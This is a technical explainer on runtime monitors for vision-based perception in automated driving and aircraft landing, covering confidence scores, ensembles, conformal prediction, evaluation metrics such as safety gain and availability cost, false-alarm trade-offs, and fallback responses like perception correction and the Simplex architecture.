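The aviation regulator EASA distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the "situation representation", which is the model's internal description of the scene. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) finds that the third still lacks a monitor. It proposes a stricter condition, under which the monitor discards a prediction if the internal features that the model has been shown to rely on are absent. For a landing system, these might include features that respond to the runway's edges. The monitor could therefore reject a confident prediction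 even when the image looks normal. The paper also uses the term "out-of-model-scope" for this condition. A prediction can pass the check and still be wrong, because a model can find the right features and miscalculate the position.

### Confidence and energy scores

The cheapest OMS monitor uses the scores that the model already produces. A classifier calculates a number called a logit, z, for each class and converts the logits into confidences that add up to 1:

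confidence in class k = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The monitor rejects the prediction if the highest confidence is below a threshold. The conversion, known as softmax, depends only on the differences between the logits, so it discards their overall size. The energy score keeps that information:

energy score = ln Σ e^(zⱼ)

(Some papers put a minus sign in front, which reverses the direction of the threshold.) Suppose a network produces these logits for two images:

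| Image | Car | Truck | Bus | Highest confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 6 | 98% | 12.0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | −2 | 98% | 4.0 |

The network is equally confident about both images, but it responds much more weakly to image B, which may contain none of the three vehicles. If correctly classified training images usually score above 8, the monitor can use 8 as its energy threshold and reject image B.

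Neither score can catch a mistake when the model responds strongly to the wrong class. A truck that produces the logits of image A will pass both checks as a car. Engineers also developed most of these scores for classifiers, which always give one answer per image, whereas a detector can return any number of answers, including none.

### The missed object

If a detector misses a pedestrian, its output has no entry for that pedestrian. Suppose it correctly reports a car and a cyclist, each with a confidence of 0.97, but misses a person standing between them. A confidence monitor accepts the output because both scores are high. A box monitor, which examines the values behind each detection, also accepts it because both sets of values are ordinary. Both monitors therefore miss the most dangerous error possible in that scene, the failure to detect the person.

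The monitor could also examine the weak candidates that the detector discards, but this would probably cause many false alarms, as lowering the confidence threshold would. If the detector produced no candidate where the person stands, the monitor would have to analyse the whole image, run other detectors on it, or use earlier frames.

### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task, usually with different starting weights or different parts of the data. The monitor runs all of them on each image and measures how much they disagree. If M models give the probabilities p₁ to p_M that a pedestrian is present, their average and spread are

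p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_M) / M

spread = √(Σ (pₘ − p̄)² / M)

If five models output 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for the same image, their average is 0.58 and their standard deviation is 0.35. The output depends on details of training that should make no difference, which suggests that the training data contain little information about this kind of image. If all five models output 0.58, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero, and every output indicates that the image is ambiguous.

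With object detectors, the monitor first has to match the boxes from the different models. An ensemble can then reveal an object that the main detector misses, because the other four models report it. But five detectors need about five times the computing power of one. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs a single network several times with different neurons randomly switched off. This saves memory and training but still requires several runs per image.

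An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members make. Gottschalk and colleagues found that training the members on separate data only partly reduces these shared errors. If five detectors were all trained on images without anyone lying on the road, they may all report an empty lane when someone is lying there, with no spread in their outputs.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper leaves the model unopened and estimates the chance of an error from the circumstances. Developers first label a set of test cases with factors such as rain, sun position or image blur. A program then splits the cases into groups whose error rates differ as much as possible, usually with a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the factors. For each group, the developers calculate an upper bound on the error rate from fresh test cases. During operation, the wrapper determines which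 group the current situation belongs to and reports that group's bound:

| Group (invented numbers) | Test cases | Errors | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, high sun | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Wet road, low sun | 300 | 12 | 6.4% |

The bound for the first group follows from the rule of three. The bound for the second is well above the observed rate of 4% because 300 cases leave considerable uncertainty. A system that tolerates an error probability of at most 1% would accept the model's output in the first group and reject it in the second.

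The bounds include missed objects, unlike a confidence score, because the tests count them as errors. But the wrapper gives every image in a group the same value. It can indicate that the detector fails in up to 6.4% of cases on a wet road with a low sun, but not whether the detector has just missed someone. The wrapper also doesn't account for triggers that aren't among its factors, and it selects the wrong group if the rain sensor's reading is wrong.

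### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that includes the correct one with a chosen probability. It works with any model and any error distribution.

Suppose a detector draws boxes around cars, and developers want to enlarge the boxes so that at least 90% of them contain the whole car. They take 19 labelled images that played no part in training, each with one detected car. For each, they measure how far the car extends beyond its predicted box on the worst side. In order of size, the results in pixels are

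0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 25

With n calibration images and a permitted error rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest result, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th result is 12. The system therefore adds 12 pixels to every side of each new box. The guarantee is

P(the enlarged box contains the car) ≥ 1 − α

To see why, add the new car's result to the 19 others. If all 20 are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, the new result is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20. The chance that it is among the lowest 18, and so no larger than the margin, is 18/20, or 90%. (Ties can only raise it.)

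When conformal prediction is used for classification, the calibration score can be 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct class. The method then returns the set of classes whose scores are low enough. A monitor can reject images for which this set contains both "car" and "pedestrian". Dario and colleagues cite applications to railway signals and runway detection.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

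Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a vehicle. If the calibration images come from summer and the new one comes from a foggy morning in November, the new result is more likely to be the largest of the 20, and the guarantee no longer applies. Consecutive frames from a single drive are also a problem because they resemble each other more than they resemble frames from the next drive.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 99% of images are clear and the enlarged boxes contain the car in 91% of them, overall coverage is still 90% even if every box in fog is wrong. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With only 19 images, about one set in 12 gives a margin whose true coverage is below 80%. A larger set reduces this variation, and strict targets require one. The calculation needs at least 9 images for α = 0.1 and at least 999,999 for α = 10⁻⁶, because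 with fewer images k exceeds the number of results. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't remove the need for large amounts of test data.

In the car example, the guarantee covers only detected cars, because a missed car has no box to enlarge. A related method, conformal risk control, can limit misses by adjusting the confidence threshold. Developers calculate the average share R of objects missed per calibration image and choose the highest threshold for which

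(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 images and a limit of 5%, R can be at most 4.9%. If the images are exchangeable, this limits the average share of missed objects, but it doesn't identify which objects the detector missed. If the detector produces no candidate for 6% of the objects, no threshold can meet the limit.

### Checks over time and against physical rules

Real objects don't change size or vanish from one moment to the next, so a monitor can check whether the detector's output is physically plausible. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) describes a monitor that learns the typical characteristics of objects from labelled datasets and tracks objects across consecutive images. The monitor flags objects that have an unusual size or position, change class, or disappear.

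A monitor can check size with a single camera. On a flat road, an object's height follows from the height of the camera and two distances in the image:

object height = camera height × box height / distance from the horizon to the bottom of the box

Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and the detector labels something a pedestrian. Its box is 200 pixels tall, and the bottom edge is 60 pixels below the horizon. The formula gives a height of 5 metres, so the detection is probably wrong. It might be a figure on a billboard. The formula gives wrong heights on a hill, so the monitor needs a tolerance or a map of the slope.

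To check detections over time, the monitor predicts where each known object should appear next. If a car appears to move 10 metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, which would mean a speed of 360 km/h, either a position or the match between the two detections is wrong. If a car 30 metres ahead disappears when it was too far from the edge of the image to have left the view and nothing could have hidden it, the detector has probably missed it.

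A consistency check catches a missed object only if the detector found it earlier. An object missed from the start breaks no rule, and the worst misses can last for many seconds. Consistent errors also pass the check. For example, a life-size picture of a car on a wall has a plausible height and moves through the image as a parked car would.

Rules based on typical objects can create errors. If the labelled pedestrians are always taller than they are wide, a person lying on the road breaks a rule based on those labels. A monitor that deletes implausible detections would then turn a correct detection into a miss, so it is safer to keep the detection and raise an alarm.

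### Predicting missed people with a foundation model

Developers can also train a monitor on a detector's past failures. Dario and colleagues mention an early example by Rahman and others that predicts when a detector has missed a traffic sign. Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), which Zimmermann and colleagues published in March 2026, predicts when a detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a foundation model that learned general visual features from many unlabelled images.

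Zimmermann and colleagues used the detector YOLOv8 and 64,115 photographs with people from the COCO training set, keeping a tenth of them for tuning. They labelled a photograph "unsafe" if the detector missed anyone in it and "safe" otherwise. KGFP converts the detector's features and DINO's features into two lists of 64 numbers, d and w. In between, it lets the detector's features draw on DINO's. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

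s = (d · w) / (‖d‖ × ‖w‖)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training makes the score high for safe photographs and low for unsafe ones, but doesn't change the detector or DINO. The monitor rejects photographs that score below 0.843, a threshold chosen so that it wrongly rejects 5% of the safe photographs in the tuning set.

The angle check is also meant to catch unfamiliar images. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.125, so an input that produced random features would almost certainly fail. A real network may not produce random features for unfamiliar images, so the experimenters tested the check on COCO-O, which contains cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather.

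They compared KGFP with several other monitors. KNN measures the distance to similar training images, GRAM checks correlations between features, and ViM measures how far the features depart from their usual patterns. All three use the detector's features and saw only safe photographs in training. DINO-ViM applies ViM to DINO's features, and DINO-MLP is a classifier trained on DINO's features with the safe and unsafe labels. The table shows the share of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted:

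| Monitor | COCO photographs | Average over COCO-O |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| DINO-ViM | 65.2% | 31.7% |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| DINO-MLP | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 34.2% |

The share rises because KGFP rejects many of the photographs in which the detector missed someone, not because the detector finds more people.

On ordinary photographs, monitors that look for unfamiliar features hardly help, which supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that familiarity is a poor guide to errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because KGFP was trained on labelled failures and these monitors were not. DINO-MLP had the same labels but not the detector's features. Replacing KGFP's angle with an ordinary classifier, while keeping both sets of features, gave 83.7%, so the angle itself adds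 less than one percentage point. Most of the gain seems to come from combining labelled failures with both networks' features.

The improvement on unfamiliar images is much smaller. The share rises from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather, the category most relevant to driving. ViM does better than KGFP on sketches, and KNN does better than KGFP on handmade objects. The paper's results on new kinds of images average 34.2%, although its conclusion claims about 85% on these as well.

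The detector still misses 15.5% of the people in the ordinary photographs that KGFP accepts. KGFP gives each image a single score, so it can't show where a missed person is. It also has to run DINO alongside the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to add considerable computing time, but they haven't measured the delay. Both networks receive the same image, so if glare completely hides a pedestrian, neither has any information about that person. KGFP can then raise an alarm only if it has learned to associate the glare itself with missed people.

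## How well monitors work and what they cost

To judge a monitor, developers have to count the errors it catches, the errors it lets through and the correct outputs it rejects. A monitor could let no errors through by rejecting every image, or never interrupt the system by accepting every image, and be useless either way.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed a measure for each of these. In their general form, the measures compare how safely and how successfully a whole system operates with and without the monitor. Dario and colleagues use a simpler version for single images. For a test with n images,

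safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 60 of those and 90 of the other 900. The safety gain is 6%, the residual hazard 4% and the availability cost 9%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's error rate, here 10%.

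The monitor catches 60% of errors (the safety gain divided by the error rate) and has a false-alarm rate of 10% (the availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs). A monitor that rejected images at random would reject the same share of wrong and correct outputs, so the gap between these two percentages shows how well the monitor distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones.

### Why a familiarity score doesn't measure safety

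Researchers often score monitors by how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than to a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. AUROC is calculated without the detector's output, so it would be the same whether the detector handled every unfamiliar image correctly or none. Like mAP, it combines all thresholds into a single number.

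Zimmermann and colleagues calculated AUROC for a different task, which was to distinguish photographs in which their detector had missed somebody from those in which it hadn't. Three monitors that look for unfamiliar features scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, barely better than guessing. KGFP, the monitor they trained on labelled failures, scored 92.9%.

Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on an image classifier, using small photographs with altered brightness as the unfamiliar images. One monitor used the classifier's internal features. Its results work out to rejecting 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the correct ones, the same as rejecting answers at random. The other used features from an autoencoder and was much better at recognising altered brightness. It rejected 57% of the wrong answers, but also 45% of the correct ones.

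### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to the runway detector described earlier, with an ODD monitor, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor and an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation, all drawn from the 64% of LARD's training images that met the stated operating domain. They kept each runway's images together because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of training images into the validation set. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast model suited to real-time use on board.

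The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, each showing one runway. The experimenters kept images from outside the operating domain for the ODD monitor to reject. They required an IoU of 0.7 for a correct detection, stricter than the common 0.5, and counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or added a false detection.

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (This doesn't quite fit the reported recall of 78.1%, which would mean a missed runway in at least 21.9% of the images. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

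The monitors work in series, with the ODD and OOD monitors before the detector and the OMS monitor after it. The last column of the table follows from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
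| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, from 20.2% to 10.5% of the 2,212 images, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of the images. Most of the reduction came from accepting fewer images. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted, only slightly less often than without any monitor.

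The three monitors caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct outputs, so they did only a little better than chance. Most of that advantage came from the OMS monitor, which caught 20% of the errors and rejected 8% of the correct outputs. The OOD monitor also caught 20% of the errors but rejected 19% of the correct outputs. Adding it to the other two reduced the residual hazard from 12.7% to 10.5%, but rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced it about as much.

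Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because their combined safety gains are close to the sum of their individual gains. The monitors do reject largely different images, but so would three random monitors, so this alone doesn't show that they detect different kinds of error.

The ODD monitor rejected about 20% of the test images, and the detector was right on more than three quarters of those. The developers make no claim about images outside the operating domain, so the monitor is supposed to reject them even when the detector is right. The loss of availability therefore depends on how narrow the domain is as well as how good the monitor is. Inside the domain, the detector was still wrong on almost one image in five.

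### Results on corrupted images

The second experiment used the corrupted test images, with five kinds of corruption at three strengths each. The ODD monitor can't detect these corruptions, so it takes no part here. The detector made more errors on every corrupted set than on the original images. The table shows four of the 15 sets, with the OOD and OMS monitors working together:

| Corruption | Errors without monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Correct outputs accepted |
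|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 0.2% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 5.0% | 60.2% | 13.7% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 39.9% |

With medium defocus blur, the monitors rejected every image, including the 57.9% that the detector got right, so the residual hazard is zero. The OOD monitor alone rejected every image in 5 of the 15 sets.

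Rejecting every image can still be the right response. With heavy Gaussian noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, so rejecting them all discarded few correct detections. The written operating domain also excludes fog, so a monitor that rejects foggy images enforces a limit that the ODD monitor couldn't check. Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable because such corruptions are relatively rare. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the aircraft can do without the detector in fog.

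The two monitors did worse on frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. At medium strength, they rejected 29% of the wrong outputs and 35% of the correct ones. The outputs they accepted therefore had a higher error rate (41%) than the whole set (39%).

With heavy noise, the OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct outputs. One probable reason is that it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway altogether. Dario and colleagues point out that OMS monitors depend on the model and are therefore sensitive to whatever disturbs it. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before the detector runs.

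They conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical systems. They describe false alarms as the main challenge of monitoring and leave for future work a detailed analysis of how much monitoring reduces availability.

### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

The runway detector was wrong on one image in five. A detector fit for use would be wrong far less often, which makes a monitor's alarms less informative. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors in a million frames, and a monitor catches 90% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

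errors caught = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

More than 99% of the monitor's alarms are false. At ten frames per second, a million frames take about 28 hours, so it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. In a laboratory test with 500 wrong and 500 correct outputs, the same monitor would catch 450 errors and raise only 5 false alarms.

Improving the detector lowers the proportion of alarms that are justified. If the detector made 10 errors in a million frames instead of 100, the monitor would catch 9 and still raise about 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be justified with 100 errors, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%. Demonstrating such a low rate takes a large test, for the same statistical reasons that apply to the detector.

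*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tests monitors on road images. The dangerous errors, missed cars in the region ahead, occurred in about 0.5% of images. A neural-network monitor caught most of them, but its availability cost was 77%, or roughly 160 needless rejections for each dangerous miss caught. The paper's own monitor, based on fuzzy rules, had an availability cost of 3% but caught none of the dangerous misses. These figures are approximate because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor in the test, and in the paper they don't.

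Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of acting on them. In the million-frame example, acting on the alarms is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one error outweighs the harm of about 111 needless interventions (10,000/90). *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation for simulated robot arms that respond to an alarm by stopping and restarting the task. Even if a monitor recognised every failure immediately, needless restarts would outweigh its benefit once the false-alarm rate passed a threshold of between 2.0% and 3.3%.

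The real monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on conventional detection and timing scores, but acting on their alarms was no better overall than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. This result doesn't apply directly to vehicles, because a failed attempt in these tests only wastes time, while avoiding a collision with a pedestrian would justify far more needless stops.

### Choosing a threshold

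Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) measured this trade-off for the lidar detector CenterPoint on nuScenes. Its monitor calculates simple statistics, such as averages and maximum values, from the detector's internal features. The paper counted a frame as wrong if the detector missed any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames (15.25%).

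The first two columns below come from the paper, and the others follow from them:

| Share of errors caught | False-alarm rate | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 7.6% | 20.3% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 3.1% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 1.5% | 54.4% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 0.8% | 64.3% |

Every version of the monitor had to reject more than 90% of correct frames to catch 99% of errors. At the 50% setting, the monitor caught about the same share of errors as the three runway monitors together and rejected a smaller share of correct outputs (24% against 39%). The comparison is loose because the sensors, tasks and definitions of an error all differ. Yatbaz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Dario and colleagues, presenting their monitor as a lightweight additional signal for a larger system rather than a standalone safety mechanism.

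They also tested the detector's own confidence as an alarm signal, and it did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 43.6%. They think this is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, so at least one detection usually has a high score.

### Waiting for several frames

As with the ODD monitor, waiting for several flagged frames in a row suppresses brief false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags each frame with probability α and the frames are independent, it wrongly flags K frames in a row with probability α^K. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives this rule for detecting faulty robots, along with the resulting delay of at least K − 1 samples.

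In the example with a million frames, requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce the false alarms from 10,000 to about one. The monitor would respond two frames later, which is 0.2 seconds at ten frames per second, or 5 metres at 25 m/s. It would miss any error that lasts only one or two frames, but those are rarely dangerous. If an error lasts ten frames and the monitor has an independent 90% chance of flagging each one, it has a 99.5% chance of flagging three in a row.

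But false alarms can persist from frame to frame, just as misses do. If each false flag is followed by another with probability 0.9, the 10,000 false flags form about 1,000 runs averaging ten frames. About 810 of these runs last at least three frames, so waiting for three frames removes only 19% of the false alarms. Waiting for 20 frames would remove about 86%, but it would delay every correct alarm by 1.9 seconds. The monitor's failures can also persist, so a long miss by the detector can go unflagged throughout.

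Earlier frames can help a monitor without any waiting. Yatbaz and colleagues gave their monitor the current frame and the three before it, covering 1.5 seconds. When catching 95% of errors, it had a slightly lower false-alarm rate than the same monitor using only the current frame (75.9% versus 81.8%).

### What single-image tests leave out

Dario and colleagues scored each runway image separately, but an aircraft receives a sequence of images. At 70 metres per second, the approach in their operating domain takes about 77 seconds. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the test images. If the rejections were scattered at random, a system taking one image per second would rarely go more than a few seconds without an accepted one. But if they were concentrated in certain approaches, about four landings in ten might have no usable runway detection. Safety gain, residual hazard and availability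 cost would be the same in both cases. The test also used only synthetic images, and it doesn't show whether a box that fails the strict IoU limit would have led the aircraft off course.

Tests on isolated images can understate how well a system works on video. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) argues this about its own system, which raises an alarm only after several frames confirm it.

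They can also make a monitor look much better than it is. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes replaying the same scenarios with and without a monitor to count the accidents it avoids and the interventions it makes needlessly. Guerin and colleagues did this in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. Their monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a detection appeared implausibly, for example by popping up suddenly in front of the car. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare:

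| What the experimenters scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

When tested on single images, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and raised few false alarms. In the simulated drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much because each false alarm ended the drive. If each frame independently had a 6.5% chance of causing a false alarm, the car would stop after about 15 frames on average, out of an intended 220. A real car could set off again after a false alarm, so the simulation exaggerates the loss of driving time. The simulated car also stops instantly, so the results overstate how well the monitor would prevent accidents on a road.

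False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor checked each candidate. If the monitor rejects the only good site, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 when they scored its verdict on each candidate, but only 0.108 when they scored the site the drone finally chose.

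## What the system does when perception cannot be trusted

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can stop, slow down, leave more room, drive on using a more cautious estimate of its surroundings, switch to a simpler obstacle detector, or hand control to a person. When errors are rare and most alarms are false, the mildest response that removes the danger is usually best, because needlessly slowing by 10 km/h does far less harm than needlessly stopping in a motorway lane.

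| Response | What the system needs to know | Time it takes | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the estimate | How wrong perception can be | One computing cycle | The correction can be wrong too |
| Widen safety margins | Where an object could be | Seconds, to open a larger gap | Other cars move into the gap |
| Slow down | How far ahead perception is reliable | Seconds | A driver behind reacts too late |
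| Switch to a simpler channel | Whether that channel still works | One cycle, plus room to brake | Needless braking, loss of abilities |
| Hand control to a person | Whether the person is ready | Seconds, often more for a remote operator | The person misjudges the situation |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | Where the vehicle can stop and how to get there | Seconds to minutes | The vehicle blocks the road or hits somebody on the way |

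The system can't always work through these responses in order. If a stopped car is 65 metres ahead and the vehicle needs 62.5 metres to stop, it has to brake at once.

### Correcting the estimate

The mildest response is to keep using the perception component and change only the estimates it passes on. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on a simulated car that follows another car and stays in its lane. Suppose the perception component estimates from a camera image that the car ahead is 40 metres away, but in fog the true distance could be anywhere from 32 to 44 metres. The correction gives the controller 32 metres, so the car drives as if the gap were that short.

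The method builds on a perception contract, written M. For each true state x of the vehicle and its surroundings, M(x) is the set of estimates that perception may produce. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in all the weather that the contract covers, the actual estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever estimate in M(x) it receives.

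Nobody knows the true state during a drive, so the method uses the contract in reverse. From an estimate y, it works out every state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

If the contract allows estimates of 26 to 40 metres when the true distance is 32 metres, but only 22 to 36 metres when it is 28, an estimate of 40 metres rules out 28 but not 32. The method then drops any remaining state from which the car could no longer stay safe, and picks the riskiest of the rest. The risk score rises as the car gets closer to the car ahead or to the edge of its lane, or turns further away from the lane's direction. The controller then receives the values that a perfect sensor would report in the chosen state.

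Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under three assumptions. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect. The contract must conform, meaning that the true state is always in the set and the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. Finally, any action safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one.

The last assumption is natural for following distance, since braking for a car at 32 metres is also safe if that car is really at 44, but it is doubtful for steering. Suppose the controlled car could be either 1.2 metres left of the lane's centre or 1.1 metres right of it. The left position is riskier, so the controller steers right, which could take the car out of its lane if it is really on the right. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk score by trial to satisfy the assumption, but the two positions need opposite steering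 whatever the weights are.

### The CARLA experiment

The researchers tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the original perception, based on the detector YOLOv8 and the lane-finding network LaneNet, it safely completed only the 9 scenarios in clear weather. In the other 45, which all had fog or rain, it hit the car ahead or left its lane.

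The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) safe, and the 9 that were already safe stayed safe. In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so it didn't avoid danger simply by driving very slowly. The researchers deliberately chose extreme weather, so the 73% isn't an estimate of the share of failures the method would prevent on real roads.

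In the 12 scenarios that the method didn't recover, the logs showed that the true state was sometimes outside the set, which violated the theorem's conformance assumption. The researchers had obtained the set from a Bayesian neural network rather than from a proven contract. Such a network gives a spread of answers instead of one, and they had trained it on data drawn from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. On data the network hadn't seen, its set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the theorem requires 100%.

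If these failures were independent, a drive with 100 estimates would have a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding them all. Since most of the corrected drives ended safely, many of the failures were probably harmless or occurred close together. The steering method also seems to matter. Nine of the 12 unrecovered scenarios used one method, three used another, and none used the third, which drove on the same roads in the same weather.

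Correction works poorly for a missed object. If the detector reports no car, the road may be empty, or a car may be anywhere the detector could miss one. If the system assumed the riskiest of these possibilities, it would always drive as if an undetected car were at the limit of its stopping distance, and it would brake to a halt on an empty road.

### Leaving room and slowing down

A planner can also use the whole set of possible states without choosing one. It keeps the vehicle's path clear of the entire region where an object might be. Developers can set the region's size from test errors, for example with conformal prediction.

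Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s. The car behind reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², while the car ahead could brake at 8 m/s². With v as the speed of the car behind and u as the speed of the car ahead, the gap has to be at least

v × 0.5 + v²/(2 × 5) − u²/(2 × 8) = 12.5 + 62.5 − 39.1 ≈ 36 m

Suppose perception can overestimate the gap by 4 metres and the other car's speed by 2 m/s. The planner has to assume the car ahead is doing only 23 m/s and would stop in 33.1 metres, which raises the required gap to about 42 metres. Adding 4 metres for the distance error gives 46 metres, 10 more than with perfect perception. Opening the gap by 10 metres takes 10 seconds at 1 m/s below the other car's speed, so the planner has to start well before the danger arises. On a busy motorway, another driver may also pull into the longer gap, in which case the car has to drop back again.

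*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses an "existence region", which covers every place an obstacle could reach by a given time. The region grows with time if the obstacle can move. A pedestrian who is standing still and can accelerate at 2 m/s² could cover t² metres in t seconds. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² takes 2 seconds to stop from 10 m/s. By then the region extends 4 metres, so it reaches the car's path if the pedestrian is 3 metres away from it. From 7.5 m/s the car stops in 1.5 seconds, when the region extends only about 2.3 metres. A lower speed therefore shrinks the regions that the planner has to avoid. If perception is so poor that they still cover the whole road, the car has to stop.

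Slowing down takes distance as well. Going from 25 to 15 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 100 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² shortens the distance to about 33 metres but is more dangerous for the traffic behind. If the driver behind was travelling at the same speed and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the two cars are closing at 32 km/h by then, compared with 11 km/h under gentle braking.

### The Simplex architecture

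When caution isn't enough, the system can take control away from the complex software. The Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for control systems, has a complex controller for normal operation, a simpler, verifiable safety controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while the system is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the safety controller, starting there, can keep the system within its safety limits from then on.

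Take a safety controller that can only brake, at 5 m/s², in a car travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The car can recover as long as the obstacle is at least 62.5 metres away. But if the decision module checks ten times a second, the car travels another 2.5 metres before the next check. If the complex controller accelerates at 2 m/s² in that time, the stopping distance also rises to 63.5 metres. The module therefore has to switch at 66 metres. If it waits until 50 metres, the safety controller works perfectly and the car still hits the obstacle at

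√(25² − 2 × 5 × 50) ≈ 11 m/s, or 40 km/h

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a switching rule that doesn't need a fixed distance. The rule predicts every position the vehicle could reach and switches if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or with another vehicle's predicted positions.

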